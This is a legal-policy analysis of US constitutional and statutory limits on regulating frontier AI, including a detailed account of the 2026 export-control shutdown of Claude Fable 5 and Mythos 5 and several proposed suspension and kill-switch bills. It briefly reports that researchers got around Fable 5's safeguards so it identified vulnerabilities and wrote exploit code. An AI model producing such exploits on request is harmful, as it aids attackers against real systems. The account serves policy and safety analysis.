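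Ordinary approval before release raises fewer problems, because officials have time to hear the developer before they decide. A disclosure law mostly has to be clear. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernal found in the xAI case that AB 2013 was probably clear enough, even though its list of required topics was not exhaustive. Courts demand more clarity from criminal laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would threaten developers with 20 years in prison, so they would need a way to tell beforehand whether a model was superintelligent.

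### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. When a rule only restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Refusing to approve a model would rarely require compensation, because the developer keeps the model and can improve it and reapply. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban the sale of legally acquired eagle feathers without compensating their owners.

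Disclosure is riskier because a trade secret loses its value once rivals know it. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it submitted while the government promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing the government might publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and blocked a Massachusetts law that could have exposed the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

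xAI made a takings claim against AB 2013 as well. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found the company's claims too general and abstract. It didn't help xAI that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries without apparent difficulty, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. Jones Walker thinks the claim is more interesting for models released before the statute existed, because their developers had no warning.

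The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets, which removes most of this problem. S. 2938, the compulsory testing bill, could require developers to give their model weights to the Department of Energy. That requirement is much safer legally for Congress if the bill also forbids the department to share the weights.

When a takings claim succeeds, the government usually has to pay compensation, but the law stays in force. Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act could require large payments. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But the Act's pause has no end date, and a company with a half-finished data centre worth $10 billion would have a better claim than the owner of an empty plot.

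### Conditions on a benefit

A government may be free to withhold a benefit, but it cannot always require people to give up a constitutional right to receive it. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could choose which AIDS programmes to fund, but could not require the organisations it funded to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions on how the money is used from attempts to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme.

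Most conditions on access to public compute or federal land would be lawful. An agency could require a developer to test every model it trains on a public cluster, but could not require it to stop criticising the government's AI policy.

Permission to sell a product is a harder case. In Monsanto, the Court treated permission to sell pesticides as something the government could exchange for safety data. In 2015 it refused to extend that reasoning to raisins, because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not hazardous, and selling an ordinary crop is not a special government benefit. A frontier model that can help someone make a weapon looks more like a pesticide. Congress therefore has a reason to tie any demand for data to a specific danger and to exempt harmless models.

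### What a state can require of developers elsewhere

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and this also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not favour its own companies or place burdens on interstate trade that are clearly excessive relative to the local benefits. But its laws can affect businesses beyond its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the farms supplying the state were elsewhere.

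Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that state AI laws mostly meet these tests. States lost early internet cases partly because website operators could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now check a user's location and adapt their products to each state.

That argument works better for a chatbot's features than for its training. A developer can show Californians a different warning, but a model tested for California has also been tested for Texas. The pig case still helps the state, since a farmer cannot easily apply California's rules to only the part of a pig sold there. A developer that objects can keep its model out of California. The state would have a much weaker legal position if it tried to regulate a model that a Texan company trained and used only in Texas.

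xAI has raised the commerce argument in court too. In April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broad law due to take effect that June. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists its claims as free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against the company until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it. Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The lawsuit may have put pressure on the state, but it did not produce a precedent against AI safety laws.

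### The December 2025 order

The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider campaign. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order mainly directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, the commerce secretary to list "onerous" laws within 90 days, and agencies to consider withholding grants from states with such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the largest sum at stake was part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

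Trump's order did not and could not cancel any state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and an executive order is none of these. A federal regulation can displace state law, but only because a statute gave the agency the power to make it. The order had no AI statute behind it because Congress had not passed one. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a state law stops applying only after the Commerce Department refers the law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction.

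The threat to withhold grants has a similar weakness. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a president can't attach a condition to federal money unless Congress authorises it, and the condition must be clear and related to the grant's purpose.

The government's best legal argument against SB 53 is probably that it violates free speech. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* reported that the task force was looking at that law as a possible target. The climate ruling has since strengthened the free speech case against the law's risk assessments, but not against its rules on reporting incidents to the state.

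States have not waited for the outcome. Six months after the order, they were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* reports that New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Congress, unlike the president, can preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the former congressman Brad Carson calling that a "generational mistake". The preemption in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects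 but has no expiry date.

It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The audit category includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers get approval before training or releasing a model, so a state could not introduce its own approval system for such risks.

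States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children and their control over what their own agencies buy. Some other state rules, such as California's protection for whistleblowers, would probably survive because section 9 doesn't mention them. California's protection matters because the FRONTIER Act doesn't protect whistleblowers. A state might also forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model and leave enforcement to the courts, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. That ban would involve no report, audit or approval, although developers would argue that it conflicted with the federal system as a whole.

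The word "new" is likely to cause lawsuits. The sponsors intend to displace parts of existing state laws, but a state could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming the sections it wants to displace.

### When state law meets a president's diplomacy

Federal foreign policy can also override state laws. In 1996 Massachusetts stopped its agencies from buying from most companies that did business with Burma, because of the military government's abuses. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions, let the president tighten or lift them, and told him to develop a strategy with other countries. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law. Massachusetts and the federal government had the same goal, but the president could not offer Burma relief from sanctions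 if a state kept its own.

The Supreme Court went further in American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), where no federal statute displaced the state's law. To help Holocaust survivors and their families, California had required insurers to publish details of policies they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licence to operate in the state. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German fund would handle such claims, and had promised to try to persuade the states to respect that arrangement. By five votes to four, the Court held that California's law had to give way, even though the agreement did not say that it overrode state law. The dissenting justices wanted a clear statement before a president's policy could override a state's.

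California's insurance law was a disclosure duty with a licence at stake, so it resembled a safety condition on AI. Now suppose Washington and London agreed that a model which passed British government tests could be sold throughout the United States without further checks. Illinois's audit requirement would contradict that promise, and its fate would depend on the form of the agreement:

- If Congress approved the agreement by statute, Illinois would almost certainly lose. It would probably also lose if Congress had passed a law giving the president flexible power over AI testing and telling him to negotiate, as in Crosby.
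- If the president acted alone, the government would cite Garamendi, but Illinois would have a good defence. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Court refused to let a president order state courts to obey an international judgment, and described the earlier cases on executive agreements as a narrow group about settling claims. An agreement on AI testing settles no claims, and protecting residents from dangerous products is traditional state business.
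- If the understanding were non-binding, Illinois would very probably win. In 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's argument that its climate diplomacy displaced California's carbon-market agreement with Quebec.

An agreement that set only minimum standards would cause less conflict, because a developer could obey both it and a stricter state law. But Crosby shows that a stricter state law can still be a problem. If American negotiators offered to relax a testing rule in return for a Chinese concession, but California kept the same rule, China would get less than it had bargained for.

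Congress can use the statute that approves an agreement to limit who may challenge state laws for conflicting with it. When it approved the agreements creating the World Trade Organization in 1994, it provided that only the federal government could ask a court to set aside a state law for conflicting with them. A similar clause for AI would prevent developers from challenging state laws under the agreement and let the federal government decide which ones to challenge.

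## What happens when the executive sets the conditions alone?

In June 2026 a letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide, three days after releasing them. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and no judge had reviewed the decision. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court has ruled on whether they were lawful.

### From a voluntary scheme to a worldwide shutdown

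*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Their developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

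A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

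Then Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for stated items or recipients, and the department often uses them to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. In this one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States (except permanent residents) and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented.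 Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, American customers included.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, the model the public used. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back online the next day.

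Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. Anthropic also made voluntary promises to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing.

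### How dangerous was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, which made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Lutnick said afterwards that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

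Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It also warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

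The company's later tests support its position. Every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 was taken offline. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's evaluator, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. These accounts come from the company, but it had little reason to misquote an agency whose goodwill it needed.

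Officials did not need to be certain before acting, though. An exploit can spread within hours, and a demonstration by a respected company was a fair reason to demand a quick fix. The remedy is harder to defend. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block the particular technique, or to suspend security-related requests, while keeping the model available for other uses. Instead, it regulated access by users' nationality because it was using an export law.

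### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on an existing export regulation.

The section lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute gives a notice to a single company as an example of such a control, which helps the government's case. But it provides for these controls on technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. Four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Members of Congress (2026)). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

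The regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that worry. But the regulation covers only particular countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians.

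Both grounds also depend on treating use of a model as an export. When someone in Paris types a question to Fable 5, the model runs in a data centre and sends back an answer, but its weights stay in the data centre. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is an export. Giving a foreigner inside the United States controlled technology can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself, for example by showing the person source code. A user of Fable 5 never sees its code or weights.

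The government has two replies. The first is that access might still give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. But export rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The same reasoning should apply to a model. The second and better reply, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building an item on the export list. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to proofread a contract.

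In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote access is not an export. That advice weakens both the June letter and the November rule on data centres. So does the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to give the department power over such access.

The government therefore had a weak case for the letter's worldwide scope. A narrower order requiring a licence to send Mythos 5's weights to China would have been much easier to defend.

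### The lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, used Fable 5 and employed programmers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, saying it had lost overnight the tool at the centre of its product (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion argued in its complaint that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in War on the Rocks). The president's emergency powers over foreign transactions were a possible fallback, but they exclude "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exclusion covers a model's answers.

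The claim had to be this broad because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company therefore has to show that officials had no such power or that they violated the Constitution, not just that they weighed the evidence badly.

Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case soon after the controls ended. No judge had ruled on its arguments, so another company that received such a letter would have no precedent to rely on. Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement but not the legal theory behind it.

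Anthropic never brought its own case against the letter. It was talking to the people who could restore its product, and a lawsuit might have taken longer than building a new classifier. Other developers would probably make the same choice, so the company with the most at stake is often the least likely to test the government's power in court.

### OpenAI's staged release

Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

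OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune (2026)) but made clear that this was not its preferred way to release models. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and by 8 July the administration had lifted the restrictions (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

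A company is not entirely free to refuse a request when it has just watched a competitor lose its main product for refusing one. The Center for American Progress calls the combined result a de facto licensing regime and says it contradicts the order of 2 June. The description of the practice seems fair, but section 3(c) of the order would not have helped either company in court. It says only that one section of the order creates no licensing power, so it didn't stop Lutnick from using a different law. The order also denies anyone a right to enforce it.

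A request is also harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI had no document to take to a judge, and its agreement would have undermined any later complaint. Yet the request did less damage than the Anthropic letter, because it came before customers had started using the model, a technical agency tested the model during the delay, and the restrictions ended in about two weeks. The process was close to the approval before release that some legislators want, but it had no published standards, deadline or way to appeal. According to MLex, an official named Kessler was asked in Congress whether the administration would publish industry-wide rules for these reviews, and answered, "I think that's going to happen."

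### Presidential power with, without and against Congress

The usual test of what a president can do alone comes from Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became more influential than the Court's main one. He described three situations:

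- When Congress has authorised an action, the president has Congress's power as well as his own, and courts will nearly always uphold the action.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events and on how Congress has behaved.
- When the action goes against what Congress has decided, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

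Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. In 1947, Congress considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Other statutes allowed seizures, but Truman had not met their conditions.

The government would put the June letter in the first group because Lutnick cited a statute. If the 2018 act covers remote access by every foreigner, the government is right, and the letter was probably lawful, even if unwise. If the act doesn't go that far, a commerce secretary has no general power to use instead, and the letter would have to rest on one of the president's own powers.

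The president could point to his roles as commander-in-chief and in foreign affairs. Truman made a similar argument about a war already under way, and it failed because the steel mills were private businesses in the United States. Anthropic's American customers were in the country too. Stopping a foreign army from obtaining the weights would be closer to the president's responsibilities, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

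The Remote Access Security Act is weak evidence that Congress forbade the letter. One chamber voted to grant the department a power, which suggests that members thought the department lacked it, but Congress as a whole did not refuse to grant it. The identification process in the 2018 act is better evidence. If Congress set steps for controlling a new technology and the department skipped them, the letter starts to resemble Truman's seizure. But a court would probably avoid these constitutional questions and decide only what the statute means.

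The voluntary framework needs no authority from Congress, since a president may ask companies for help. But Trump would need a statute to order every developer to submit its models for 30 days, and none clearly gives him that power.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating the company a supply-chain risk and telling all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

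A government can choose what it buys, and the Pentagon doesn't have to use a model whose developer restricts how soldiers use it. The ban on contractors using Claude goes much further. If it applied as described, an aircraft manufacturer could not have used Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts, such as planning menus for its staff canteen.

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). She called the administrative record behind the measures "slim".

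Anthropic lost in a different court a month later, on 25 September, when a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under another statute (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The Next Web reported in October that the company had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute made people suspicious of the June letter. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to apply them to other models with similar abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later, however, suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general. Still, OpenAI got a quiet request, while Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties. Without a published standard, an outsider cannot tell whether the difference came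 from the facts or from a grudge.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. Besides the bill's ordinary duties on developers, section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This table applies the deadlines in the US House of Representatives text to the dates of the Anthropic case:

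| Date in 2026 | What section 8 would have required or allowed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 15 June | Last day to send Congress a copy and the preliminary reasons |
| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
| 30 June | The real controls ended |
| 22 July | Last day for the secretary's decision, if Anthropic had applied on 22 June |
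| 27 July | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless the secretary has already replaced it with a final one |
| 25 October | A final order issued on 27 July lapses after 90 days, unless the secretary renews it |

Anthropic would have been better off under the bill. The order would have had to describe the dangerous circumstances, the conditions for lifting the suspension and any fix that would remove the danger. Anthropic could also have asked the secretary to lift the order at any point, and he would have had 14 days to answer. The bill allows an order to cover only certain users or purposes, so Lutnick could have suspended Fable 5 only for security work.

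The courts would have been little help, because a judge could review the evidence only after a final order. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 12 June, the secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide, 12 days after the suspension ended. If Anthropic had not asked for a hearing, the secretary could have made the order final from about 23 June, and Anthropic could have sued that day, but the judge would have had until 3 July just to set a timetable.

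A bigger gap is that ordinary review never becomes available if the secretary withdraws a provisional order or lets it lapse, because there is then no final order to review. A secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on bad evidence that no judge would ever examine. The secretary could not suspend it again on the same facts, because the bill forbids a second provisional order without materially different circumstances.

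The wording preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. It fits less well the claim that a developer in Anthropic's position would want to make, that the secretary had used a valid power to punish the developer. Courts are reluctant to read statutes as shutting out constitutional claims, so a judge would probably hear the case, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the act.

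It could fix the larger problem by letting a judge examine the evidence for a provisional order within a week or two, in private if necessary. Federal judges already work at this speed. A temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

### Would the exclusivity clause have stopped the June letter?

Section 8(l) of the bill is meant to stop officials from bypassing this procedure. It would make section 8 the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would count as authority for such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could go to court at once.

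If this had been law in June and Lutnick had openly based the restriction on catastrophic risk, it would have belonged in Jackson's third group, and the president would almost certainly have lost. Lutnick instead cited an emerging technology and the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain it.

Anthropic could have argued that the real reason was catastrophic risk. The clause applies if such risk is a "substantial part" of the ground for an action, and Sacks had publicly compared the bypass to a cyber weapon. But Lutnick could have replied that he never claimed the danger met the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would then have had to insist that the government thought its product catastrophically dangerous, which would have been awkward.

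So the clause probably wouldn't have barred the letter. It also gives officials an incentive to be vague. A secretary who believes that a model could cause a disaster next week has to write down reasons, report to Congress and hold a hearing, but none of this is required to send an is-informed letter based on a vaguer worry about national security.

A better clause would restrict orders according to their effect. Congress could bar anyone in the executive from suspending a model's general availability inside the United States because of its capabilities, except under section 8. It could leave ordinary export licensing alone, so that officials could still keep weights from a named foreign army. The clause would have prohibited the June letter, which was so broad that Americans lost access to the model.

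Section 8(l) has two other limits. Only the developer could sue under it, so a customer such as Legion would need another legal route. It would also do little about the request to OpenAI, because a company that has agreed to wait doesn't need a court ruling that the request is unenforceable.

### A kill switch, or a judge first

Rep. Ted Lieu, who also signed the June letter, chose a different department and trigger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend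 risky uses and shut a model down completely. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Disobeying an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

The department could give such an order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. People had got round Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not escaped anyone's control, and nobody reported deaths or damage. The bill's conditions fit July's Hugging Face breach much better than they fit the Fable 5 case.

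Anthropic's draft bill would make the government prove its case to a judge before blocking a model. Judges can act within hours in an emergency and can look at secret evidence, so this need not be slow. The difficulty is the standard of proof. On the evidence Anthropic described in June, the government would almost certainly have lost, which may have been the right result. The government might also lose when the danger is real but the tests are inconclusive.

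| | Who can stop a model | When | Could the government have used it on 12 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Commerce secretary | Risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain it | It did |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if the secretary was willing to call the bypass that |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a loss of control or serious harm | Probably not |
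| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court | Only with a judge's agreement |

The best arrangement would probably combine the middle of this range with faster review. The secretary could suspend a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, but would then need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. This would protect the public during the first days, when officials know least, and limit the harm from a mistake. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds a good reason to put any such limits in a statute: they would bind the next administration too.

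### When the government is the user

All these proposals limit what officials can do to a developer, but O'Keefe (2026) worries about what officials could do with the models in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Presidents depend on soldiers and civil servants who can refuse an illegal order, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI system that did the work of a whole department might do none of these. O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to approve the most dangerous government uses of AI one at a time, much as the Senate confirms department heads.

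Congress would first list "protected use cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. AI would be illegal in these areas by default, except for testing and for narrow systems that Congress had approved in advance. To use anything else, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could amend the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill. Officials who knowingly broke the ban could face prosecution.

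For example, the Justice Department might want a system that combined tax records, camera footage and purchased data to find possible crimes and apply for warrants. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A president could also use it to investigate political opponents but not allies, and it would be very hard for a defendant to prove this selective targeting. Under O'Keefe's plan, the department could build and test the system but could not use it on the public until Congress passed a law allowing it.

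The default is the strongest part of O'Keefe's proposal because the president would need a majority in Congress. After the June letter, members of Congress who objected could only ask questions, and stopping Lutnick by statute would probably have taken enough votes to override a veto.

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical staff, and proposes a new congressional research office to help. A harder problem is that approval would be difficult to take back. A president whose party controlled both houses could get a surveillance system approved in a week, and a later Congress would need two-thirds of each house to repeal the approval over his veto. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems. Every approval should probably expire, so that a president who wanted to keep a system would have to persuade each new Congress.

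## What must a US president get from Congress to make an AI agreement binding?

A president can bind the United States to an AI agreement without a vote in Congress, but can rarely bind American AI developers that way, because usually only Congress can change the laws they must follow.

| Route | Vote needed | Effect in US law | What the executive must tell Congress | How a later president can leave |
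|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Some treaties work like a statute; others need a statute first | The Senate gets the full text before it votes | Under the treaty's exit terms; presidents usually do this alone, though Congress has tried to restrict it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses, before or after signing | The approving statute can change US law | Text and legal basis, in monthly reports | Under the agreement's exit terms; the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
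| Agreement on the president's own authority | None | Little, outside a few areas such as settling claims against foreign governments | Text and legal basis, in monthly reports | Under the agreement's exit terms, alone |
| Non-binding instrument | None | None | Text and legal basis, if the instrument is significant and not exempt | At once, alone |

### The two routes with a vote

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part, so even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republicans. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, such as accepting inspections of American data centres only above a certain size. The House has no vote on a treaty, but it votes on any money or new law that the treaty requires.

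A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in each house and the president's signature on the bill. Ending Senate debate on the bill usually takes 60 votes, which would mean winning over four Republicans instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. Congress can approve such an agreement after negotiators have signed it, or authorise a whole class of agreements in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) cites the CLOUD Act as an example of advance authority. That law lets the executive make data-sharing agreements, but only with countries that protect privacy well and meet other detailed requirements. Congress could write a similar law for AI, letting the executive recognise another country's model tests if that country's evaluator met listed standards.

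Some statutes make the executive submit a proposed agreement to Congress and wait before it takes effect. If the agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, the president can veto the resolution and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. If the agreement takes effect only once Congress approves it, the president needs a majority in both houses.

Congress has much less power to make a president negotiate in the first place. The Congressional Research Service recounts that a federal appeals court held that a law ordering the secretary of state to negotiate an agreement on sea turtles breached the separation of powers. Congress has kept passing such orders, and some presidents have treated them as advice. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would tell the executive to negotiate with other countries, and a president could treat that as advice too.

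### The two routes without one

The president can make some binding agreements without Congress, but the limits of that power are unclear. The Supreme Court has clearly accepted it for settling claims against foreign governments but has not defined it much beyond that. Since late 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has cited only the president's constitutional powers as the legal authority for a security agreement with Ukraine, an agreement setting up the Board of Peace, and several economic agreements in the Indo-Pacific.

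Whether a president needs Congress depends largely on whether officials can keep the agreement with the powers and money they already have. Without Congress, a president could agree with Britain to share the results of tests the two governments had already run on frontier models. If the agreement also required Google to submit its next model for testing, the president would need a statute that let an official demand the model.

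A law dating back to 1961 bars the president from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or a further statute. An agreement that capped the training of military AI models could easily fall under that law.

A non-binding instrument is quicker still, and presidents use it even for important matters, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that political pressure often makes governments comply with such deals, but a government can usually end one immediately and faces no legal sanction for breaking it.

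### Medellín v. Texas

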